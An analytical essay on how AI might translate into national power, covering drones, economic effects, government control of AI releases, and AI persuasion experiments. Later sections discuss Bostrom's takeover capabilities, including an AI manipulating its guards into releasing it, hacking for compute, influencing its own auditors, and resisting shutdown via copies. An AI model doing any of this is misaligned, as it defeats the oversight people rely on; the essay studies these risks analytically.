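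Earlier offset strategies tried to avoid matching an opponent's numbers, but small drones are useful largely because armies can lose so many of them and keep fighting. Ukraine made more than a million in 2024 with a far smaller economy than America's. A country that falls behind in manufacturing could therefore lose a contest fought with small drones even if it has better AI.

The Pentagon is also changing its organisation. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unify and improve military drone operations (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Two months later the command was still not fully established, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes new instructions for completing it. The military also has a task force to adapt drone technology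 faster (Vincent, *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy*, 2026).

New rules for writing military software with AI took effect on 8 September (Harper, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026). The rules could matter as much as the drones, because opponents in Ukraine constantly change their jamming and tactics, and an army that takes a year to approve a software update will fall behind.

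American commanders expect their adversaries to have the technology too. General Dan Caine, the country's top military officer, said in September that his forces must assume they will be "hunted by autonomous systems" (Harper, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*, 2026).

### How long the leads lasted and what they bought

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and the New Look remained the main American strategy for about eight. The lead in precision weapons lasted longer. Assault Breaker began in 1978, its first parts reached a war in 1991, and Work judged in 2014 that rivals had caught up. If $f$ is the time the leader takes to field a technology and $c$ is the time until rivals field their own version, both counted from the same starting date, then

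$$\text{lead} = c - f = 36 - 13 = 23 \text{ years}$$

This is a rough estimate, because different weapons spread at different speeds and Work had an interest in stressing the danger. The lead lasted partly because the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and China was still poor. A richer rival would probably have caught up sooner.

Under this formula, a lead in military AI could be short. When armies on both sides can buy similar technology from commercial firms, $c$ may be only slightly larger than $f$. It could even be smaller, and the country that invented the technology would then be the second to use it well. A secret system that rivals could not buy or copy would give its owner more time, as the F-117A did, but the owner would still have to build and organise a force around it.

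The United States designed precision weapons for a war in Europe, but they also proved useful in Iraq, the Balkans and Afghanistan, so they were fairly fungible within warfare. They were much less help in governing a country after the enemy's army had gone. In 2003 American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, then fought insurgents in Iraq for years. In Afghanistan they had stealth aircraft, armed drones and satellite-guided bombs that the Taliban could not match, but the Taliban still retook Kabul in August 2021.

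## How new technologies have raised national power, and the record of AI so far

The offset strategies gave the United States a lead in particular weapons. Steam power and electricity had wider effects because they changed how whole economies worked, and a state's economy pays for its weapons. Scholars disagree about whether such technologies most benefit the state that leads the newest industry or the state that adopts a broadly useful technology most widely. This matters for AI because the country that builds the best models may not be the one that uses them most.

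### Leading industries or wide adoption

In *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), the political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson argue that a few new industries, such as cotton textiles, railways and later electronics, drive long-term growth and the rise of leading states. The first country to dominate such an industry faces little foreign competition, so its firms earn unusually high profits. Its government can spend part of that wealth on a navy or loans to allies. Other countries eventually copy the industry, so by this argument a state should try to be first and protect its lead.

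Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, lists the features of these technologies: they spread widely, they lead to further inventions, and the core technology keeps improving.

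A general-purpose technology raises productivity slowly, because firms first have to redesign their equipment and retrain their workers. Steam engines added little to British productivity growth before about 1830, six decades after James Watt patented his improved design. This delay gives other countries time to learn about the invention. Ding therefore expects the country that adopts the technology across the most industries to gain the most, and thinks wide adoption depends on many ordinary engineers and technicians rather than a few brilliant scientists.

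The gain to a country is roughly

$$\text{gain} \approx \text{share of the economy that adopts} \times \text{productivity gain among adopters}$$

If a new technology raises output by 30 per cent in a tenth of the inventing country's economy, the country's total output rises by 3 per cent. If a follower uses an inferior version that raises output by only 20 per cent, but in two-fifths of its economy, its total output rises by 8 per cent.

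Ding tests the two accounts on three periods. He attributes Britain's rise during the first industrial revolution mainly to the spread of iron machinery through many trades, rather than to cotton mills alone. France had better elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, adapt and repair machines.

In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. The United States led in using machine tools to make parts uniform enough to be interchangeable, a method that spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. By 1913, on Maddison's estimates, American income per head was about 8 per cent above Britain's, while Germany's was still 26 per cent below it.

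In the late 1980s, Japanese firms made about half of the world's semiconductors, and many observers expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding argues that this was because computers spread through more of the American economy, helped by universities that trained far more software engineers than Japan's did.

In each period, Ding checks whether the growth came early or late in the technology's life, whether the rising state led in inventing it or in spreading it, and whether many industries or only a few contributed. Japan is his most useful case because the leading-industry account's prediction failed there. Scholars who study only countries that rose would miss it.

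Three periods are a small sample, however, and each has other explanations. Japan's property and share prices collapsed around 1990, and its population was ageing. American manufacturers may have adopted machinery because land was plentiful and workers were scarce and expensive, in which case those conditions could also explain the high incomes. It is also easier to identify the general-purpose technology after seeing which country grew.

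Ding's theory is about economic leadership, which is still a resource. The United States was the world's leading economy when it lost in Vietnam.

### Which militaries adopt

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out his adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it, and that cost matters less when civilian firms already make the technology.

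To estimate how easily an organisation can change, Horowitz considers how narrowly it defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how old it is. Analysts can judge all three before a war, as they can the conversion components in the RAND framework.

| Innovation | Cost | Organisational change | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carrier warfare | High | Large | Very few navies mastered it |
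| Nuclear weapons | High | Smaller | Mostly among states that could afford them |
| Suicide terrorism | Low | Large | Mainly among newer groups |

Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies did more to make carriers the centre of a fleet. Whoever masters an innovation that is both expensive and disruptive can expect a long lead. A cheap but disruptive innovation can instead favour newcomers, who have fewer habits to give up. Horowitz uses this to explain why the Provisional IRA, an old organisation with established methods, never took up suicide bombing. Another possible explanation is that the group expected its supporters to find such attacks repellent.

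Horowitz applied the theory to AI in a 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He compared AI to the combustion engine, because it can improve many weapons without being a weapon itself. He expects AI to spread quickly and early leads to be short if commercial firms develop most of it. Military systems with no civilian equivalent would spread more slowly. In either case, armed forces would have to reorganise, which is the step at which Assault Breaker stalled.

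### New elements, new weights and new aims

An innovation can also change what counts as a resource. Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, describe this in terms that fit the indices of Cline and Wang. Suppose an analyst writes a state's power as a weighted sum of its resources:

$$P = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

An innovation can turn a resource into a new element of national power, as railways did with steel, the internal combustion engine with oil, and nuclear weapons with uranium. It can also change how much an existing element matters. Ballistic missiles, for example, made oceans less valuable as protection.

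Innovations can also change what states try to do, which indexes that add up the elements of power leave out. Before the industrial revolution, productivity grew so slowly that conquering land was one of the main ways to become richer. Industrial states could grow by improving their own factories instead. Daniels and Chang don't propose an index of their own because they doubt that any fixed formula works for every contest.

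For AI, they identify four new elements of national power: data, skilled AI researchers, computing power and organisations adapted to AI. An air force may own thousands of sensors, but someone has to label, clean and combine their data before the air force can train a model on it. It also has to guard against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data to change how the model behaves.

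Armed forces sometimes resist such changes for reasons unrelated to cost. Many European armies did not copy Napoleon's mass armies even after his victories, because doing so threatened the social hierarchy their officers depended on. The US Air Force preferred bombers to long-range missiles until Eisenhower intervened. Daniels and Chang suggest that medium-sized states may sometimes adapt faster than large ones.

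They expect population to matter less as machines take over routine mental work, and scientists and engineers to matter more because AI will make each of them more productive. The second prediction assumes that AI will keep needing human scientists, an assumption that looks less safe now than it did in 2021. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026. If machines can do most of a scientist's job, a country with few scientists could buy access to the machines, and scientific talent would matter less.

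Daniels and Chang think AI may change what states aim to do. They worry that cheap surveillance will tempt more governments into authoritarian rule. More than 1.5 per cent of East Germans worked for the secret police as employees or informers, and software could do much of that work. They also think states may put more effort into influencing foreign populations, though that depends on how persuasive AI turns out to be.

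Analysts can use this framework to decide what to look for, but it doesn't estimate any of the weights. Almost any change in a country's fortunes would fit one of its categories.

### A model of AI sovereignty

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, try to describe how the new elements affect one another. They define AI sovereignty as how far a country controls its own AI. Their model, published in June, is a diagram of causes and effects without estimated numbers.

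In the diagram, demand for AI creates a shortage of some input, such as chips, electricity, water, data or skilled workers. The shortage prompts investment, which adds capacity after a delay and allows demand to grow again. The delay differs by input, so a country with plenty of chips may still have to wait for power stations. Clancy and Naugle expect AI capability to grow quickly, then level off when a country reaches the limits of its domestic and foreign supplies.

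A rival can try to lower those limits. On 1 March 2026 Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with cheap drones, and debris from another drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks put very expensive equipment out of action, and services in the region failed.

Clancy and Naugle propose measuring a country's national power in AI by its total computing capacity and by how many leading models it can field, both now and across earlier generations. Its sovereignty in AI would be the share of each that the country itself controls. A country with half its computing capacity at home and half abroad would score 0.5 for sovereignty over computing capacity.

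These are measures of resources, like CINC's tonnes of steel. The model assumes that more computing means more national power, so it can't provide evidence for it. It also leaves out efficiency gains, which let a country do more with the same chips.

### What AI has added to the economy

The largest visible effect of AI on the American economy so far comes from building it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 840 billion dollars a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the AI boom.

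By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that the United States imported three-quarters of the extra equipment and construction, and imports do not add to GDP. The domestic part was therefore

$$1.3 \times (1 - 0.75) \approx 0.3$$

per cent of GDP, which is also about the total effect he finds once the model allows for higher interest rates and other reactions. Rising share prices made households richer and encouraged them to spend, which brings the combined effect to about 0.6 per cent. He cautions that this is one model and not the definitive truth.

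Building the data centres would have raised GDP by about the same amount if they had never run a useful program, so none of this is conversion of machine intelligence into power. The construction also shows that the American lead is constrained by its dependence on foreign factories. The spending may grow much further. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection of 10.3 trillion dollars from 2025 to 2032, a larger share of the economy than the railway boom took.

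Productivity would be better evidence of conversion, but the effect there is small. Furman sees signs of a gain but calls them "debatable and not large". In July he told the Chinese business news service Yicai that he thought AI might have added roughly half a percentage point to American productivity in total since 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). Productivity grew by about 2.1 per cent a year over that period, or some 14 per cent altogether, so AI would account for about one twenty-eighth of the growth.

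He also estimated that perhaps 10 per cent of firms had learned to use AI well enough to make significant gains. Most had not used it on a large scale, and some had become less productive because they were paying people to experiment with it. His two figures are consistent if the successful firms produce about a tenth of output and AI has made them 5 per cent more productive, since $0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.005$. This calculation ignores the losses at firms still experimenting.

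Other economists see even less effect from AI. Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told 冯 that in 2026 American firms were getting less output from the same workers and machines.

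Official statistics miss some benefits. RAND points out, for example, that GDP largely overlooks free services such as chatbots. This omission matters less for national power than for welfare, because the value a student gets from a free chatbot does little to help a government pay for ships.

AI companies have done much better than the wider economy. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached 100 billion dollars in annualised revenue by July 2026, more than the 90 billion that expert forecasters had expected by the end of the year. This counts as power conversion, because customers are paying for the models' cognitive work and money is among the most fungible resources in Baldwin's ranking.

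But revenue is a gross measure, and Beckley's objection to gross measures applies to companies too. Data centre spending is more than eight times the two companies' revenue, although many other firms use those data centres. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in July that its revenue had risen sharply but it was spending more cash than it took in, according to 冯. Annualised revenue of 100 billion dollars is only about 0.3 per cent of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad.

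### The government and the companies

On 12 June 2026, the US government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

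Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to get round Fable's safeguards. It objected that the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, but it obeyed the order. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, report that the government partly relaxed the order in late June and lifted it on 30 June, less than three weeks after issuing it. By 1 July Anthropic had restored global access to Fable. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

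In Dahl's arithmetic, the government's $M$ was close to 1, because Anthropic would almost certainly not have withdrawn its best products that evening without the letter. The company had some of the most capable AI in the world, but the government had legal authority, which decided the matter. The case shows a limit on a company's ability to convert AI into power. The government exercised its power successfully, though over a very narrow scope.

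The letter also affected other firms. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the partners as vetted. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now approves important releases in practice, although an executive order of 2 June said it created no licensing requirement. The Center is a liberal think tank critical of the administration, but OpenAI's own announcement supports its account of the GPT-5.6 release.

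Its author, Adam Conner, returned to the subject in Lawfare that October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) notes that the government had still not published its framework for new models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing those models with other governments.

The order may have hurt the United States. Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off overnight, which gives their governments a reason to want their own AI. Kitchen describes the same risk with American financial sanctions. It is too early to know whether many governments will pursue their own AI as a result.

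Fable and Mythos did nothing to stay online, and their owner cooperated. The case therefore doesn't show whether governments could switch off an AI system that tried to resist or had copies running elsewhere.

### Local opposition and Chinese models

Local residents have less formal power over AI than the Commerce Department, but they can oppose the data centres it needs. Clancy and Naugle note rising resentment of AI and of the rapid construction of data centres. The Center for American Progress also sees growing public distrust of AI turning into anger at data centres.

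Local resistance could also constrain conversion, though more loosely. A company that meets resistance in one town can build in another, though it would lose time and perhaps pay higher prices. Resistance matters more if electricity and water are already scarce, as in the model by Clancy and Naugle, who add that a foreign rival could try to inflame local resentment.

Foreign competition could erode the American lead even if nothing stopped American companies from building. According to the Center for American Progress, American developers are clearly ahead, but Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are developing very advanced models. Both have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so American firms can use them without paying an American developer.

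If many American firms switched to such models, the United States would gradually lose its lead on the leading-industry account, because American developers would lose customers and cheap rivals would limit what they could charge the rest. On Ding's account, the same change would look better for the United States, because cheap models would help more American firms adopt AI, and those firms would keep the productivity gains whoever trained the model. Furman leans the same way. According to *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), he thinks being first in AI will probably matter only in some areas.

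China's gain would also be uncertain. Its developers earn little from models that people download for free. Washington was able to withdraw Fable, but Beijing can't withdraw a model from a company that already has a copy. China could benefit if a model contained a hidden weakness, or if engineers everywhere became used to Chinese tools.

### Judging stronger systems by an early record

Most of this evidence concerns AI that firms were using between 2024 and mid-2026, and AI has improved quickly since. Todd reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent by September 2026. Productivity statistics for 2026 can hardly reflect abilities that arrived in the autumn. Todd correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, but greatly underestimated what the models would be able to do.

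AI's small effects so far don't rule out large ones later. In 1900, nearly two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first power stations, electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. By 1920 they supplied about half, according to the economic historian Paul David in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Many owners first had to replace buildings designed around a central steam engine. A sufficiently capable AI might shorten such delays by planning the new factory, but someone would still have to pay for it and get permission to build it.

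## Surveys and experiments on attraction and persuasion

An AI that had planned a new factory could try to get permission for it by persuading officials or the public. Bostrom's list of abilities includes social manipulation, and researchers have recently run large experiments on how well chatbots change people's minds. Scholars of international relations have argued since 1990 about whether changing minds leads to changes in policy, and in particular whether popularity abroad helps a country get its way.

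### Soft power and its critics

The political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term "soft power" when many Americans believed their country was in decline. It means getting desired outcomes by attraction instead of force or payment. In *Soft Power and Great-Power Competition*, a collection of his essays, Nye (2023) recalls adding up American military and economic resources and feeling that something was missing.

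Olbios' *Nye on Soft Power* says a country's soft power comes from its culture, its political values (only if it lives up to them) and its foreign policies (only if others see them as legitimate). In one of Nye's examples, an institute that China opens in Manila to teach Chinese culture will attract few Filipinos while Chinese naval vessels are chasing Philippine fishing boats.

Critics find the concept of soft power vague. Defence in Depth's *The worrying talk about soft power* (2015) points out that every country appeals to somebody, and questions whether this is power at all. Duck of Minerva's *What's the Matter with Soft Power?* (2025) argues that the term confuses the type of resource with the way a state uses it. A navy can attract people by bringing aid after an earthquake, and a state can use cultural ties to coerce.

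Nye replies that the sceptics define power too narrowly, as giving commands. Attraction can get a country what it wants without commands, though he accepts that it often has only a diffuse effect and can backfire. In the 1980s foreign companies admired Japan's industrial methods so much that they copied them, which reduced Japanese firms' market power.

This reply shows that attraction can be a form of power, but not when it will work. Nye observed in 2004 that American films and music had become more popular in Britain, France and Germany over twenty years, while support for American policies there had fallen. It is unclear whether that counts for or against his theory.

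Another objection is that soft power rests on hard power (force and money). The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1996 that a culture becomes attractive when people see it as the source of a country's wealth and strength. Nye points to actors that attract others without much force. Osama bin Laden had very little military power and did not pay the September 11 hijackers, who followed him because they believed his story that Islam was under threat. Norway has gained influence through foreign aid and peace mediation.

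*Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush, 2021) provides better evidence than single examples. It compares people interviewed just before a foreign leader's visit with people interviewed just after, using about 32,000 respondents in 38 countries. The visits raised approval of the visitors, and in most cases having a stronger military than the host did not make a visit more effective. But a visit is brief, and a country's long-standing reputation could still depend a good deal on its wealth and strength.

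In *Hard Power and Soft Power*, Gray (2011) makes the more modest argument that soft power cannot replace military force. Nye agrees, and describes soft power as "rarely sufficient by itself".

### Whether foreign opinion changes policy

A country benefits from being liked only if opinion abroad shifts and leaders there notice, have a reason to respond, and change policy. *In Search of Soft Power* (Goldsmith and Horiuchi, 2012) tested the link between opinion and policy using surveys conducted in 58 countries between June 2002 and May 2003. The surveys asked whether American foreign policy had a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect on the respondent's country. For each country, the paper subtracted the negative share from the positive share.

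They then looked at three decisions in 2003: whether the country sent troops to Iraq, whether it brought into force an agreement shielding Americans from the International Criminal Court, and how often it voted with the United States on important United Nations resolutions.

| Outcome in 2003 | 29 less favourable countries | 29 more favourable countries | Model, low opinion | Model, high opinion |
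|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent troops to Iraq | 21% | 55% | 0.2% | 64.1% |
| Court agreement in force | 10% | 31% | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Votes matching the US | 52% | 51% | 47.5% | 55.8% |

The last two columns give a statistical model's predictions for a country that is average in other respects, such as its alliances, trade and American aid. Low and high mean one standard deviation below and above the average opinion.

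Opinion mattered most for Iraq, as Goldsmith and Horiuchi had expected. They argue that leaders follow the public mainly on issues the public cares about. Newspapers outside the United States published about ten times as many articles a month on the Iraq war as on the court.

The model probably exaggerates the effect on troops. It has eleven control variables and only 58 countries, so it can fit the data closely and produce extreme predictions. The Netherlands, Spain and South Korea all sent troops even though opinion there was about as unfavourable as in the low case. Without the controls, the equation for the probability of sending troops is

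$$P = \Phi(-0.06 + 1.90x)$$

where $x$ is net opinion and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Moving from low opinion ($x = -0.41$) to high ($x = 0.12$) raises $P$ from about 20 to 57 per cent. That is a rise of 37 percentage points instead of 64, but it may be biased too, because friendly governments and friendly publics often go together for other reasons.

Turkey and Bulgaria show how public opinion of the United States can affect the support it receives. Both governments wanted to support the war in Iraq. In Bulgaria, 15 per cent of people thought American policy was good for their country and 28 per cent thought it was bad. Parliament backed participation by 165 votes to 0. In Turkey, the figures were 14 and 66 per cent. The United States had promised Turkey 26 billion dollars, and the cabinet agreed to let American troops use the country as a base. But members of parliament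 were getting hundreds of text messages a day telling them to say no to war, and on 1 March 2003 the motion to allow the troops in fell three votes short.

Nye contrasts Turkey with authoritarian Uzbekistan, which let the United States use its bases for operations in Afghanistan. He argues that popularity matters more where power is dispersed. Goldsmith and Horiuchi tested whether public opinion had more effect in democracies and found no significant difference, though 58 countries may be too few to detect one.

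Their study covers a single year and one very controversial war. An earlier analysis by Robert Keohane and Peter Katzenstein found no link between a country's opinion of the United States and whether it joined the "coalition of the willing". But the list of members included countries that sent no troops, even Turkey.

Kroenig, McAdam and Weber (2010), in *Taking Soft Power Seriously*, propose three conditions for soft power to succeed. A state must be able to reach its target through a functioning marketplace of ideas and change the target's attitude on a relevant issue, and that attitude must affect international outcomes. In Turkey, attitudes affected the outcome because parliament had a vote. They had much less effect on United Nations resolutions, which few people follow. Kroenig and colleagues checked whether their theory was plausible by looking at American efforts in the Iraq War,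 the war on terror and democracy promotion.

### Experiments with conversational AI

Studies of foreign opinion have to use whatever attitudes already exist, but in AI experiments researchers can assign conversations at random.

One of the largest studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg of Oxford University and colleagues, some of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, and the researchers compared the ratings of people who had talked to a model that tried to persuade them with the ratings of people who had not.

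Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and better prompts increased it by up to 27 per cent. Using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual made less difference. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, explains that the models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information, some of it false. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. About two-fifths of the persuasive effect remained after a month.

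In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), participants talked to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a real election. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland in 2025, at around 10 points, perhaps because Americans already had firm opinions of Trump. These effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which makes it harder to predict the effect in a real campaign.

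### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points. AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

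AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across people and models, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Much of AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the volume of its writing rather than better judgement about what to say. That advantage would shrink in settings where people read little or speak face to face.

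In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About 14 per cent of AI's effect remained. If it had continued to fade at the rate seen in the first month of the 2025 study, almost nothing would have been left, so a small part of the effect may be long-lasting.

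### From opinions to actions

Some experiments measure what people do. In a final test comparing AI with canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

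In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In Dahl's arithmetic, the second result is an $M$ of 0.197 for a scope of one signature.

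The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already sympathised with the cause. Experiments that measure only attitudes may therefore be a poor guide to what AI can get people to do.

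Signing a petition takes a minute, and the donors were giving away money they had just received. None of the experiments measured how people actually voted, whether a law changed, or whether people would obey an AI if it meant a real sacrifice. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that it would be hard to get the public to chat with a persuasive AI for 14 minutes, the median length in their attitude experiments.

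Suppose 5 per cent of voters had such a conversation, with the same results as in the experiment. Average opinion across the electorate would move by

$$0.05 \times 12.9 \approx 0.65 \text{ points}$$

at first, and the lasting shift would be only $0.05 \times 1.9 \approx 0.1$ points. A shift that small could still decide a very close election. But an opposing campaign could use AI as well, and the experiments did not have two persuaders competing for the same person. If both sides had equally good models, their efforts might largely cancel out. The companies that built the models could then gain influence by deciding which positions they will argue for.

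### Why a strong first step may not be enough

Suppose a company uses chatbots to win public support for a law that would make data centres easier to build. The probabilities below are invented, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Public opinion shifts clearly | 0.8 |
| Leaders notice the shift | 0.7 |
| Leaders have a reason to respond | 0.3 |
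| The legislature changes the law | 0.4 |

The chance that the whole chain works is

$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \approx 0.07$$

A perfect persuader would raise the first number to 1, but the total would rise only to about 0.08. If the company instead chose an issue that voters cared about twice as much, and the third number rose to 0.6, the total would be about 0.13. The campaign's $M$ would be lower than these totals if the law might have passed anyway.

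In practice, the steps are less separate than this. A very large shift in opinion is harder to miss or ignore, so a much better persuader might also make the later steps more likely to succeed. A company can also try again after a failure, though its opponents will have learned from the first attempt.

### Persuading a few officials

An AI might do better by persuading decision-makers instead of the public. In Turkey, the American plan needed only three more votes in parliament, far fewer people to persuade than the two-thirds of the public who disliked American policy. Staff who draft laws or brief ministers can matter as much as the ministers.

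In the data centre example, suppose the company has a 0.3 chance of getting a key official to listen seriously, a 0.3 chance of then persuading the official, and a 0.8 chance that the official can get the law passed. The overall chance of success is again about 0.07, even though persuasion is much less likely to succeed than it was with the public. The company would also need one conversation instead of millions.

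Officials may be harder to persuade than survey participants. They often know the subject, hear from advisers who disagree, and can lose their jobs over a bad decision. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. However, even these better-informed participants were members of the public, not officials.

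Access is another obstacle. A stranger's chatbot can't easily get a minister's attention, and identity checks may keep it out of official channels. But a system that officials or their staff already used for research and drafting would not face these barriers. It could influence them a little each day, an effect that experiments based on a single conversation with a stranger do not measure. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the people who audit AI systems, whose judgements a system with the wrong goals might try to influence. The system would already have access to its auditors, because they have to read what it writes.

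## Cognitive capability lists compared with the elements of national power

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) lists six capabilities, including social manipulation. Bostrom chose them by asking what an AI that began as only software would need to be good at to take control of the world. Most of them resemble something that Morgenthau or the RAND researchers looked for in states, but Morgenthau and RAND also counted many things that thinking cannot directly provide.

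### Bostrom's six capabilities

- Intelligence amplification is skill at improving AI systems, including the system itself.
- Strategizing means planning and forecasting well enough to reach distant goals against intelligent opposition.
- Social manipulation covers understanding and persuading people. An AI could use it to recruit helpers, talk its guards into releasing it or get a government to change course.
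- Hacking means finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, for instance to steal money or computing power.
- Technology research includes designing new weapons and surveillance systems.
- Economic productivity is the ability to do intellectual work that people will pay for. The money can then buy hardware, services and influence.

Bostrom lists tasks because he thinks we would learn very little from a general intelligence score. If we learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would have no idea what it could do. It might be extremely good only at the puzzles in IQ tests.

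He says that a system has a "superpower" if it excels sufficiently at one of these tasks. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for an online reading group, explains that the system must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The chatbots that out-persuaded champion debaters fall far short of that standard.

Defining a capability by success at a task comes close to what Kitchen calls the exercise fallacy. If an AI has the strategizing superpower only when it can outwit everyone else, then any AI with that superpower can do so by definition. We still don't know how much planning skill that would take, or whether any amount would be enough. Bostrom names the underlying skills separately, such as forecasting and rhetoric, and the conversion problem is about how far those skills lead to the result.

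Bostrom argues that an AI would not need all six skills at the start, because a system good enough at AI research could give itself the others, and a good strategist could arrange for human programmers to improve it. In Baldwin's terms, Bostrom treats cognitive skills as highly fungible with one another. He allows that a system might be brilliant at engineering and lack the other skills, but suspects that it would also need to interpret requests, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials.

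### The nearest counterparts

The matches in this table are rough judgements that neither Bostrom nor the power scholars proposed. All six capabilities are resources in the broad sense that an actor can use them to influence others. The last column gives the main way each one works.

| Bostrom | Morgenthau | RAND | Main role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | No close match | Capacity for innovation | Multiplier |
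| Strategizing | Quality of diplomacy, military leadership | Threats and strategy, instrumental rationality | Conversion |
| Social manipulation | Quality of diplomacy | Social control | Conversion |
| Hacking | Military preparedness | Combat proficiency | Resource, as a weapon |
| Technology research | Technology, under military preparedness | Technology, military research institutions | Resource and conversion |
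| Economic productivity | Industrial capacity | Enterprise | Conversion |

Strategizing has the closest match in diplomacy, which Morgenthau saw as the skill of directing a country's other assets. Social manipulation matches less well. A government can collect taxes in a distant province partly because people think it has a right to them and partly because it can send the police. A persuasive AI would have to get the same obedience with words alone.

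Hacking fits poorly into the elements of national power because Tellis and colleagues assessed combat proficiency only on land, at sea and in the air. It is also an unusual weapon because a successful attack can let the attacker take something valuable, such as a bank's money, instead of destroying it.

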